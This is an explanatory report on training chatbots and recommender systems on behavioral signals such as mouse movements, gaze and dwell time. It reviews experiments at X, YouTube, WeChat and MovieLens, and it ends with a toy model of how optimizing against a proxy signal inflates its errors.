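To test whether better predictions lead to better chatbots, Chang and colleagues used each reward model to label the 695 pairs of answers, then trained eight small language models, with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, on the labels. Each model first learned to imitate all the answers. The researchers then trained it with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

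Another AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the answers to 300 new questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The gain in the table is the average score across all eight models after preference training minus the average before it.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with workers' choices | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Webcam gaze, no mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
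| Mouse, no gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |

Mouse measurements nearly tripled the gain from text alone. Webcam gaze without the mouse added nothing, and adding gaze to the mouse measurements reduced the gain from 0.35 to 0.19, even though the combination predicted people's choices slightly better. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the advantage of the mouse over text alone is fairly certain, but the harm from adding gaze is less so.

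Chang and colleagues suspect that the combined model fitted noise in the webcam data. The breakdown by answer length gives this some support. Adding gaze barely changed the gain for short answers (0.22 without, 0.20 with), but the gain fell from 0.39 to 0.13 for medium answers and from 0.43 to 0.23 for long ones.

The workers' own choices did surprisingly poorly. Labels from the mouse model disagreed with those choices more than a third of the time, yet produced three times the gain. Chang and colleagues attribute this to confidence. A reward model produces a confidence score for each label, and their version of DPO gives more weight to labels with higher scores. The workers' choices had no such scores, so the team used ordinary DPO for them. Because the comparison changes both the source of the labels and the training method, it does not show that mouse movements provide better labels than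 people's choices. The gaze model was also a random forest, and its labels were used with the same training method, but the gain was only 0.11, so neither the type of model nor the training method can explain the mouse model's result alone.

The chatbots trained on mouse-based labels wrote answers about 11% shorter than before, so AI judges' frequent preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result either.

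The gains also varied between models. With mouse-based labels, OLMo2 1B improved by 0.68 points and GPT2-XL by 0.17. Llama 3.2 3B improved more with text-only labels (0.54) than with mouse-based ones (0.26). All eight models tested are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and nobody knows whether larger models would benefit as much.

Nearly all of these results come from the AI judge. Chang and colleagues also paid people to check 30 prompts, with two workers rating each answer from Llama 3.2 3B. This check included the version trained on both signals, but not the mouse-only version, which had the best score. The workers rated the version trained on both signals better than the untrained version in 37% of cases and worse in 15%. They found its answers more relevant but slightly less informative. They did not rate the text-only version as an improvement, though its score is −0.05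 in one of the paper's tables and −0.41 in another.

This supports the general claim that behavior can help. But on the same 30 prompts, the AI judge gave the two versions identical average gains of 0.47, so its scores didn't show the difference that people saw. The workers' overall ratings of the version trained on both signals also correlated only weakly with each other, at about 0.25.

A reward model like this also can't replace human readers the way an ordinary one does, because it needs a record of someone reading an answer before it can score it. A developer who wanted to continue training would have to show every new batch of answers to users first.

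## What happened when recommender systems optimized dwell time?

Platforms have trained recommender systems on dwell time since at least 2012, with far more users than any chatbot experiment has had. Dwell time helped them recognize clicks that disappointed users, but it also caused problems, mainly a bias towards long items. On two Chinese platforms, researchers have since tested systems that used dwell time mainly to tell good clicks from bad ones. People clicked more on one platform and came back more often to the other, but spent less time on both.

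### How seconds become a ranking

A typical system predicts how a user would react to each candidate item, including how long they would spend on it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company chose, adds up the results for each item, and shows the items with the highest totals. The company then retrains the prediction model on what people did with the items they saw.

This last step makes underestimates harder to correct than overestimates. If the model overestimates how long people will watch a certain kind of video, the platform shows many such videos and soon collects the data to correct the estimate. An underestimate can persist because the platform rarely shows those videos and so collects little data about them.

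X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to show the calculation with real numbers. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the version released in January 2026 already predicted whether a user would spend a long time on a post. By May, the model predicted dwell time both as a yes-or-no outcome and as a number of milliseconds, according to the newsletter *x just open sourced its algorithm*. X did not release the weights it was using until 13 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*).

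The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the sum. These are some of the August weights:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second of dwell time | 0.004 |
| Dwelling on the post (yes or no) | 0 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Predicted dwell time can count for more than its small weight suggests. It takes 125 seconds to equal one certain like, but the like's weight of 0.5 is multiplied by a probability, which is usually small, whereas the predicted seconds can run into the dozens.

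Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and 5 seconds of dwell time. The weighted predictions add up to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. Another post has a 4% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and 30 seconds of dwell time, which gives 0.02 + 0.025 + 0.12 = 0.165. The second post ranks higher although the user is less likely to like it or reply to it, and almost three quarters of its score comes from dwell time. This example assumes that X doesn't rescale the predicted seconds before weighting them. The blog post warns that how the model scales its predictions affects how much dwell time counts in practice.

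The same reasoning explains the large penalty for reports. Antipov notes that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score.

X changes these numbers often. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by early December it had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from 43.2 in August to 55.72. In October Elon Musk announced that X was working to better predict how long people view a post and which posts they read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X did not explain how much the new predictions would count relative to existing signals.

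Predicting dwell time directly is awkward because most people who see an item never open it. In 2016, YouTube's engineers published a method that trains a model to predict clicks but weights each click by the time watched. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as the industry standard.

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people watch it for five minutes each. An ordinary click model would put the odds of a click at 20 to 980. Weighting each click by the minutes watched changes the odds to 100 to 980, or 0.102. That is close to the average watch time per showing, which is 0.1 minutes (100 minutes divided by 1,000 showings). The approximation works as long as only a small share of people click.

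### YouTube's switch from views to minutes

YouTube originally designed its suggestions to produce views, meaning clicks on videos. Its blog post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that this rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch, and mentions thumbnails showing cleavage. YouTube changed its suggested videos to favor watch time in March 2012, and Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates the announcement to August. In October, YouTube began to rank search results by watch time too.

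YouTube now wanted suggestions that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched after the suggested video.

YouTube gave several reasons for wanting people to watch more. It took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found, though its post included no survey or other independent evidence of this. It also said more watching would bring creators a more engaged audience and its partners more revenue. Finally, YouTube wanted to grow. People watched over four billion hours a month on the site, but the average household watched several hours of television a day.

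YouTube said the change led to "less clicking, more watching" and an immediate rise in total watch time. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* also reports less clicking, but it reports that total watch time fell. Its figures show that the average view lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, while the number of views dropped to about its level of a year earlier.

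Softpedia seems to have inferred that total time fell because views fell, which doesn't follow. With each view about 17% longer, total time would fall only if views fell by more than 14%. YouTube had the totals, so its account is probably right, though it also had a reason to present the change as a success.

In the longer run, watch time grew by 50% a year after the switch, according to a YouTube statement reported in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. This doesn't show how much the new ranking contributed, because there is no comparison with a YouTube that kept optimizing views.

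Creators responded to the new target immediately. YouTube had heard that some were shortening their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, and that others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. It told both groups that this would not necessarily help. Because a recommender system can only choose among existing items, much of the distortion comes from the people who make those items.

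Users also try to game signals other than dwell time. According to *x just open sourced its algorithm*, some X users attach a two-second clip to a text post, hoping to earn credit for a video view, but X's code gives such short videos no credit. In November 2026 X also added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Mick reports that a labeled post is supposed to earn no points for predicted replies, though the public code doesn't show whether X has switched this on.

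### Long items, short items and thresholds

Measuring dwell time in raw seconds favors long items, even when people don't enjoy them. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after two minutes has spent four times as long on it as on a 30-second video they watched to the end. A system trained on raw seconds would score the abandoned video higher.

Dividing watch time by video length reverses the result, with 20% of the longer video watched and 100% of the shorter one. But this measure favors short videos, because they are easier to finish. A person who watches 12 minutes of a 20-minute lecture has seen only 60% of it, but may have valued it far more than short clips they watched to the end.

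Newer methods try to avoid both biases by comparing an item only with others of similar length. One approach that Zou and colleagues review predicts where a person's watch time would rank among watch times for such videos, for instance in the top quarter. This removes the automatic advantage of length, but it can also hide a real preference. Someone who loves long documentaries and merely puts up with short clips may have typical watch times for both.

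Watch time also accumulates when the next video starts automatically after a person has put down the phone and left the room. Among people who are watching, long engagement can come from frustration, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, as earlier work cited by Zou and colleagues suggests.

Search engines dealt with a related problem by setting a threshold. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) describes a common rule that treated a click on a search result as satisfying if the person stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds. The researchers doubted that a single threshold could suit every search. Someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm was satisfied after 19 seconds on an easy page, but the rule would not count that click as satisfying. It would count the click of someone who looked up abdominal aortic aneurysms,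 spent 55 seconds on a difficult page and left dissatisfied.

### Valid reads on WeChat

In *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023) developed a more flexible threshold for Top Stories, the article feed of the Chinese app WeChat, where they worked. They argue that a system trained on raw dwell time learns too much from long items and heavy users because these contribute the most seconds. In their view, a recommender should help people get useful information efficiently, and more reading time isn't always a sign of that.

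They began by separating what they call valid reads from other clicks. A click counts as a valid read if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It lasted more than 15 seconds.
- The person had clicked on fewer than seven items in the past week.
- It lasted longer than the shortest tenth of all visits to the same item.

Clicks under five seconds never count. The 15-second threshold comes from the distribution of dwell times, whose logarithm follows a roughly bell-shaped curve. Fifteen seconds lies one standard deviation below the average of that curve, and about 19% of clicks were shorter. The second condition retains clicks from people who rarely use the feed and tend to skim, and the third retains clicks on items that take little time to read. In a dataset of 104 million clicks, 89.6 million were valid reads, and nine in ten of these met the 15-second condition.

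Xie and colleagues then gave each valid read a weight that depends on its dwell time T in seconds:

weight = 2.319 / (1 + e^(−(T − 15)/20)) − 0.744

This curve rises most steeply at 15 seconds, where a little more time makes the most difference to whether somebody has read anything at all. It then flattens out:

| Dwell time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.13 |
| 15 seconds | 0.42 |
| 30 seconds | 0.83 |
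| 1 minute | 1.35 |
| 2 minutes | 1.56 |

A ten-minute visit earns only about 0.01 more than a two-minute one. With raw seconds it would count five times as much.

The model makes two predictions for each item, one for an ordinary valid read and one for a valid read with these weights, and the feed ranks items by the sum. On stored data, Xie and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen valid read above an item that the person had ignored or quickly left. A model trained on clicks alone did this 78.1% of the time. Adding the logarithm of dwell time as a second target raised the figure to 78.5%, and the full method reached 79.7%. The test favored the full method, because the researchers had trained it to predict valid reads.

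In a more informative live experiment, Xie and colleagues tested the method on nearly five million users for seven days. The share of recommended items that people clicked on rose by 1.9% with valid reads alone and by 2.6% with both valid reads and the weights. People also clicked on more items and looked through more of the feed, but their dwell time fell.

The reduction came from the reads that had previously taken longest. People, especially those who used the feed least, spent more time on their shortest reads. Xie and colleagues wanted this result because they hoped to give people a better reading experience without keeping them "stuck in our system".

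The researchers treat the extra clicks and scrolling as evidence that people liked the feed more. This is questionable, because clicks are the measure they set out to correct, and the researchers did not ask users how satisfied they were. But very short visits became longer, when they should have become shorter if the system had only become better at finding tempting headlines. WeChat had used the method for more than four months when the paper came out.

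### Time that people regret

Some dwell time may be bad for the user from the start. Zou and colleagues use "hesitation" to mean being unsure about a recommended item and needing more time or information to decide. This is broader than a long response time, because it can include opening the item and looking through it. They call it "tolerance" when people carry on with something after realizing they don't want it and end up feeling that they have wasted their time.

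In a survey with 5,556 valid responses, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over recommended items. In a second survey, with 2,879 valid responses, 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed after spending a long time on something that turned out not to interest them, and 70% said they would stop using a platform if this kept happening.

These percentages are probably too high for the general public. The surveys reached people through a Chinese website for software developers, and the questions were leading. One, for example, asked whether a person who clicks on a product but doesn't buy it is "not truly interested". People's answers about what they would do with an annoying app also don't reliably predict whether they delete it.

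Sixty percent of respondents agreed that ordering a product directly, without much hesitation, reflects a higher level of interest in it, which fits the drift-diffusion model (DDM). A recommender that rewards long visits to a product page would instead treat the slower shopper as more interested.

Zou and colleagues then looked for tolerance in the logs of two Chinese platforms. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks on products that people neither bought nor saved. On the short-video app Kuaishou, they measured how much of each video people watched. Users who showed more signs of tolerance one week were more likely to become less active the next.

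The Taobao result may be partly an artifact of how the researchers measured tolerance and activity. They measured tolerance as the number of clicks that didn't lead to a purchase, and activity as the number of all clicks. Someone who shops unusually heavily one week will click on many products without buying them, and will probably click less the next week simply because the first was unusual. The two measures would therefore be related even if nobody minded the wasted time.

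Their live experiments avoid this problem by comparing randomly assigned groups. They took place on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of active users. The service's ranking model had counted every click as a success. In the new version, a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than their average. For two groups, shorter views counted as failures, as if the person had never clicked. For the other two, they counted as weak successes, with less weight the further the person fell below their average.

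Each group had 80,000 users and ran for seven days. The table shows the average change in the share of users who returned the next day and in the time users spent on the platform.

| Treatment of short views | Users returning next day | Time on platform |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, first group | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Failure, second group | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak success, first group | +0.15% | +0.03% |
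| Weak success, second group | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily changes in return rates ranged from −1.8% to +2.7%, so none of the four gains clearly exceeds what chance could produce in a week. Across all 28 daily results, return rates rose by an average of about 0.5% (standard error 0.2) and time spent fell by an average of about 1.0% (standard error 0.4). Both changes are probably real, though small, and nobody knows whether they would last beyond a week. Zou and colleagues write that changes in the business and competition made longer tests impractical.

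In this experiment, using dwell time with clicks worked better than using clicks alone. The new model used watch time to identify which clicks had led to something worth watching. But total time fell as more people came back, which is evidence against maximizing it. The WeChat test had a similar outcome. In both cases, time was useful for checking whether a click had gone well, by comparing it with a threshold that took account of the user or the item.

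Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people also come back the next day out of habit or compulsion, or because they have nowhere else to go, so returning doesn't prove satisfaction either. They suggest measuring a "hesitation tax", the extra time people spend in a session before concluding that they aren't interested. A platform could then try to reduce it, if it could tell wasted time from time well spent.

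### Regulators and juries

Legal actions over engagement-driven design have looked at whole apps, of which ranking by predicted watch time is only one part.

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system, and said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm its users. TikTok called this description of its platform false. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case so that the company can respond, and does not establish that the company broke the law.

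Watch time alone could not show whether viewers were satisfied. YouTube argued in 2012 that people watch more when they are happier with what they find, but compulsive viewers also watch for long periods.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Unlike the Commission's announcement, the verdict was a finding of liability, though Meta and YouTube disputed it. The case concerned harm to one person from the apps' design and lack of warnings, so the verdict doesn't show how much of that harm came from ranking videos and posts by the time people spend on them.

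## Do automatic reactions show what people want on reflection?

A platform that ranks videos by watch time assumes that people want what they watch. There is a good case for this, since people produce behavior all day without extra effort, while few answer surveys. Behavior can also reveal preferences that people don't report. Someone may say in a survey that they want documentaries and then watch cooking shows every evening. Economists tend to trust choices over statements because statements can fail to predict behavior and people may adjust them to please the researcher, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

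Netflix also moved towards using members' behavior as a signal. It had earlier offered a prize for better predictions of their star ratings. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports that Netflix's engineers later argued that ranking by predicted ratings can leave out titles that people want to watch but wouldn't rate highly.

The objection is that people often do things they wouldn't choose if they thought about it, so watch time may be a poor guide to what they want on reflection. *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) uses "reflective equilibrium" for what people would choose if they applied their most considered judgment to all the information available.

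### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

The model applies this to a person looking at a stream of posts or videos. Each item appeals to the person's impulsive side with probability p, and if it does, they go straight on to the next one. Otherwise, their reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. Every item also takes time the person could have spent on something else, and the value of that alternative is W.

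A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective side has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second phase, only impulse keeps the person going. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases together gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

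The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and stops opening it if the expected welfare is negative. The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
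| Most tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | person quits | 0 |

A visit of ten items can leave a person much better off or no better off, and a platform that records only a visit's length can't tell which. In the last row, a visit would last 14 items and leave the person worse off by 4, so they stay away. As the platform made its content more tempting, it would see visits get longer until the person suddenly stopped visiting.

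Temptation can raise welfare in this model if more tempting items are also more enjoyable. Suppose v is 2 + 0.8p. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. The visits keep getting longer as p rises, from 5 items to 6 and eventually to almost 14, before the person quits.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. But they also assume that people's real preferences are the ones they have on reflection, and their model can't measure how strong impulse is on any actual platform.

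If opening the app is the more considered decision, return visits should be a better guide to welfare than time spent. This fits the Chinese video experiment in which more people came back while total time fell. But even in the model, a person who gains almost nothing keeps coming back.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) divides the decisions differently. In its model, the reflective side decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and the impulsive side decides for how long. That would make dwell time a poor measure of value and clicks a good one. But clickbait gets clicks without being valuable, which is a reason to discount very short visits, as WeChat's researchers did.

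### More engagement, similar satisfaction

In 2017, Zhao and colleagues compared explicit and implicit feedback in a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation website. The 1,508 volunteers each used one of six recommenders for at least a month. One recommender predicted the star ratings people would give, and another predicted whether they would take a positive action, such as opening a film's details, adding it to a wishlist or rating it four stars or more.

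People with the action-based recommender looked at about 73 pages of further recommendations on average, compared with 42 for the rating-based one. They took a positive action on 14.7% of their front-page views, compared with 7.4% for the rating-based one. But they also took more negative actions (low ratings and clicks on "not interested"), at 5.2% compared with 2.0%. Average satisfaction was 3.03 with the action-based recommender and 2.89 with the rating-based one, which was not a statistically significant difference. With only about 60 answers per recommender, the survey could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

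People who looked at more pages of recommendations tended to be less satisfied, so much of the extra activity may have been searching. A recommender that combined both predictions kept most of the extra positive actions with only 48 pages of browsing. Another learned to favor recommendations that preceded a return visit within a week, but it did not noticeably increase return visits. Its satisfaction score (2.62) was the lowest of the six, although this difference was not significant either.

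The experiment provides only limited evidence about automatic reactions because its "implicit" signal included high ratings and wishlist additions, which people make on purpose, and it did not use dwell time.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences more directly. In February 2023, they had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm selected for them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, and used this chronological list as the baseline because it reflects people's own decisions about whom to follow.

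Participants saw all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological list, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
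|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Yet participants liked the algorithm's selection only slightly better overall, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. The conflict between engagement and stated preference is clearest in politics.

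The researchers then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see tweets like them, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan, and they made people happier. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets by the other political side were removed. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, hostility fell greatly, and people didn't see more tweets from their own side.

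Milli and colleagues re-ranked twenty tweets using answers they had already collected, but a platform would have to predict people's answers for thousands of tweets. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit doesn't isolate dwell time either. The version of the algorithm that Twitter published two months later predicted ten kinds of engagement. Only some of these were passive, such as staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

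*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 Americans in autumn 2024 with the values they said they held. The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated positively with their stated values (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

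People's likes and reposts correlated with their stated values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Writing a reply takes more thought than liking a post, so a deliberate action isn't necessarily an endorsement. The sample contained only about 65 replies, so the result for replies is tentative.

### What algorithms learn from hurried choices

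If people show more prejudice when they act without thinking, an algorithm should learn more prejudice from automatic behavior than from deliberate behavior. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Automating Automaticity*.

In two laboratory experiments, participants chose four films from 42, each recommended by a stranger. The strangers' names suggested a race and gender, but the researchers assigned the names at random, so they contained no information about the films. The researchers gave some participants five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. They gave others 15 minutes and told them this was plenty.

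The first experiment had 981 participants from various ethnic groups, and the second had 753 white men. In each experiment, the researchers trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, then had both rank films for the same new people. The table shows how much recommendations from the participant's own group gained over others.

| | Rushed | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
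| Chance of being chosen, experiment 1 | +3.1 points | +1.4 points |
| Place in the algorithm's ranking, experiment 1 | 2.7 higher | about 1 higher |
| Chance of being chosen, experiment 2 | +0.5 points | +0.8 points |
| Place in the algorithm's ranking, experiment 2 | 3.3 higher | 1.9 higher |

The first experiment fits the prediction. In the second, neither group of participants showed a statistically significant preference for their own group, but both algorithms did. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out much of the randomness in individual choices, and that ranking can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into a difference of several places. This explains how a weak bias can grow, but not why the rushed algorithm was more biased when the rushed participants were, if anything, less biased. Chance may have played a part.

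The researchers then audited Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which ranks friends' posts, and its People You May Know algorithm, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they put somewhat more thought into adding friends than into reacting to posts (a difference of 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index).

For News Feed, 662 Americans rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 items. Among posts that people wanted to see equally, those by friends of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such difference in the People You May Know friend suggestions, and could rule out one larger than about 0.2 places. In a similar comparison for 200 people in India, posts by friends of the same religion ranked 1.11 places higher in News Feed, and the friend suggestions again showed no clear difference.

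The audits fit the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how much thought users put in. The researchers also measured preference differently for each. They asked how much people wanted to see a post, but for suggested friends they asked how familiar the person was, and people can know someone well without wanting to add them.

### Applying this to hesitation and gaze

Agan and colleagues suggest that hovering over a post may be more automatic than sharing it, but they had no data on hovering or gaze. If signals are less reliable when people have less control over them, gaze should be less reliable than clicks. But when gaze only follows a choice the person has already made, it adds no bias of its own.

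Response time accompanies a deliberate choice, but time pressure can make that choice more biased. Suppose, in a drift-diffusion model, that a person has no preference between two films but starts each decision 0.1 units closer to the boundary for the film that someone from their own group recommended. With a boundary of 2, they choose that film 52.5% of the time. If time pressure lowers the boundary to 1, they choose it 55% of the time, so the bias doubles from 2.5 to 5 percentage points even though their underlying preference hasn't changed.

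With the lower boundary, the person also chooses the film with the head start slightly faster (0.93 units on average, against 1.06 for the other film). A reward model that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would therefore give extra weight to the biased choices. This follows from the choice model, but nobody has tested it with real annotators.

Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments also provide evidence in favor of quick choices, since people were less likely to reverse them later. But people repeat habitual choices too, so repeating a choice doesn't prove that the person would endorse it on reflection.

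The psychology behind the distinction is disputed. Astral Codex Ten summarizes an essay that attacks the whole research program on automatic behavior, which included famous priming experiments that have since been debunked. The film experiments don't depend on those results, since the researchers varied the time limit themselves. Outside a laboratory, though, people may choose quickly just because the choice is easy.

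Agan and colleagues propose using the differences between behaviors to correct for impulse. A platform could train a model to predict which posts do better on a more automatic behavior, such as hovering, than on a less automatic one, such as sharing. It would then adjust the ranking further toward the less automatic behavior. It could also replace the less automatic behavior with survey answers from a small group of users. The first version works only if behavior gets closer to what people want as it becomes more deliberate, and the replies on X suggest it doesn't always.

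### Distorted answers

People's stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what they want on reflection, because they may want to look good, even to themselves. In their Facebook audit, Agan and colleagues tried to guard against this by not telling participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked afterward guessed. They also argue that to hide a prejudice, participants would have to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group. This argument is weaker, because someone could hide it without a tally by rating every post by a friend of another race a little generously.

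They also argue that a wish to look good should have affected the ratings of suggested friends as much as the ratings of posts. But people have less reason to flatter themselves when asked about familiarity than when asked whose posts they want to see.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce the problem by asking 20 young adults to put together a news feed for a fictional person. Participants chose more reliable news than a feed designed to maximize engagement would have shown, and rated the result as more satisfying. The researchers selected people whose stated preferences differed from their behavior, so the study doesn't show how common this gap is. People may also choose healthier things for someone else than they would want for themselves.

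Poor self-knowledge is a separate problem, and results depend on how researchers ask people what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview, while 29% preferred the baseline feed. When participants filled in a structured form instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, which was not a significant difference. Some people may not yet have a preference to report. *Beyond expert users* (2026) models users who form opinions about a product's features only as they talk with an AI agent. A survey or gaze recording at the start of such a conversation could not capture what they would eventually want.

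Careful thought doesn't always make choices less biased, either. Agan and colleagues found that people's stated preferences on Facebook hardly favored their own race, but Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by stated preference removed many from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own side may be partly deliberate. If so, a system that followed considered preferences would better reflect what its users want, but it wouldn't show them a wider range of views.

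### Tests that could separate impulse from image

Letting people choose in private would help show how much image concerns affect what they say they want. If people say they want serious news mainly because it sounds good, they should choose something closer to their usual feed when nobody is watching. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) offers part of a method. Participants compared two unlabeled feeds side by side, one ranked by the values they had stated in a survey and the other by Twitter's algorithm. Without labels, it is harder to pick a feed merely because it sounds respectable.

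In a brief comparison, people can still choose whatever catches the eye, so a stronger test would have them use each feed for several weeks and then decide which to keep. If they kept the feed they spent less time on, time spent would be a poor guide to what they want. They could also pay a small amount for their choice, so that an insincere answer would cost them money. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results are evidence against treating all use as beneficial, but they don't show which ranking would serve people better.

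To test hesitation and gaze, researchers could ask annotators to judge the same pairs of chatbot answers again after several days, with no time limit and with accurate critiques of both answers. They could train one reward model on the first round of clicks alone and another on those clicks plus response times or gaze. If the second model better predicted the choices people made after reflection, the reactions would contain information about considered preferences. If it was better only at predicting choices made under the original conditions, it would have learned more about people's first impressions.

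## What goes wrong when a model is optimized against reactions people cannot control?

People's reactions can differ from their considered preferences even before training, and training a model to produce those reactions can make the difference much larger. When a developer checks a signal against collected data, most of the answers are ordinary, and the signal passes if it is right more often than not. Training then pushes the model toward answers that get unusually strong reactions, including those where the signal is most misleading.

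### Picking the answer with the longest dwell

Suppose the time people spend on an answer depends on how valuable it is to them and how much it confuses them, since people reread what they don't understand:

dwell = value + confusion

Value and confusion are independent and normally distributed, and value has a standard deviation of 1. A system writes 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the longest dwell. The table shows how far above average that answer is. The last column shows how often the answer with the longer dwell in a random pair is also the more valuable.

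| Standard deviation of confusion | Gain in dwell | Gain in value | Gain in confusion | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 75% |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 | 60% |

The extra dwell time splits between value and confusion in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of it comes from value. If confusion's standard deviation is three times that of value, its variance is nine times as large, so only a tenth comes from value. A system that could measure value directly would gain 2.51 in both cases.

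In this example, nine tenths of what the selection adds is confusion, yet a developer might reasonably think the signal worth using. Its 60% accuracy is close to the 64% that Chang and colleagues got from mouse and gaze measurements.

Value still doesn't fall here, however hard the system searches. With the wider spread of confusion, searching 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the gain in value from 0.79 to 1.22 and the gain in confusion from 7.1 to 11. An imperfect signal does not by itself do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the error is larger for the kinds of answer that training favors.

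### Rare answers with extreme scores

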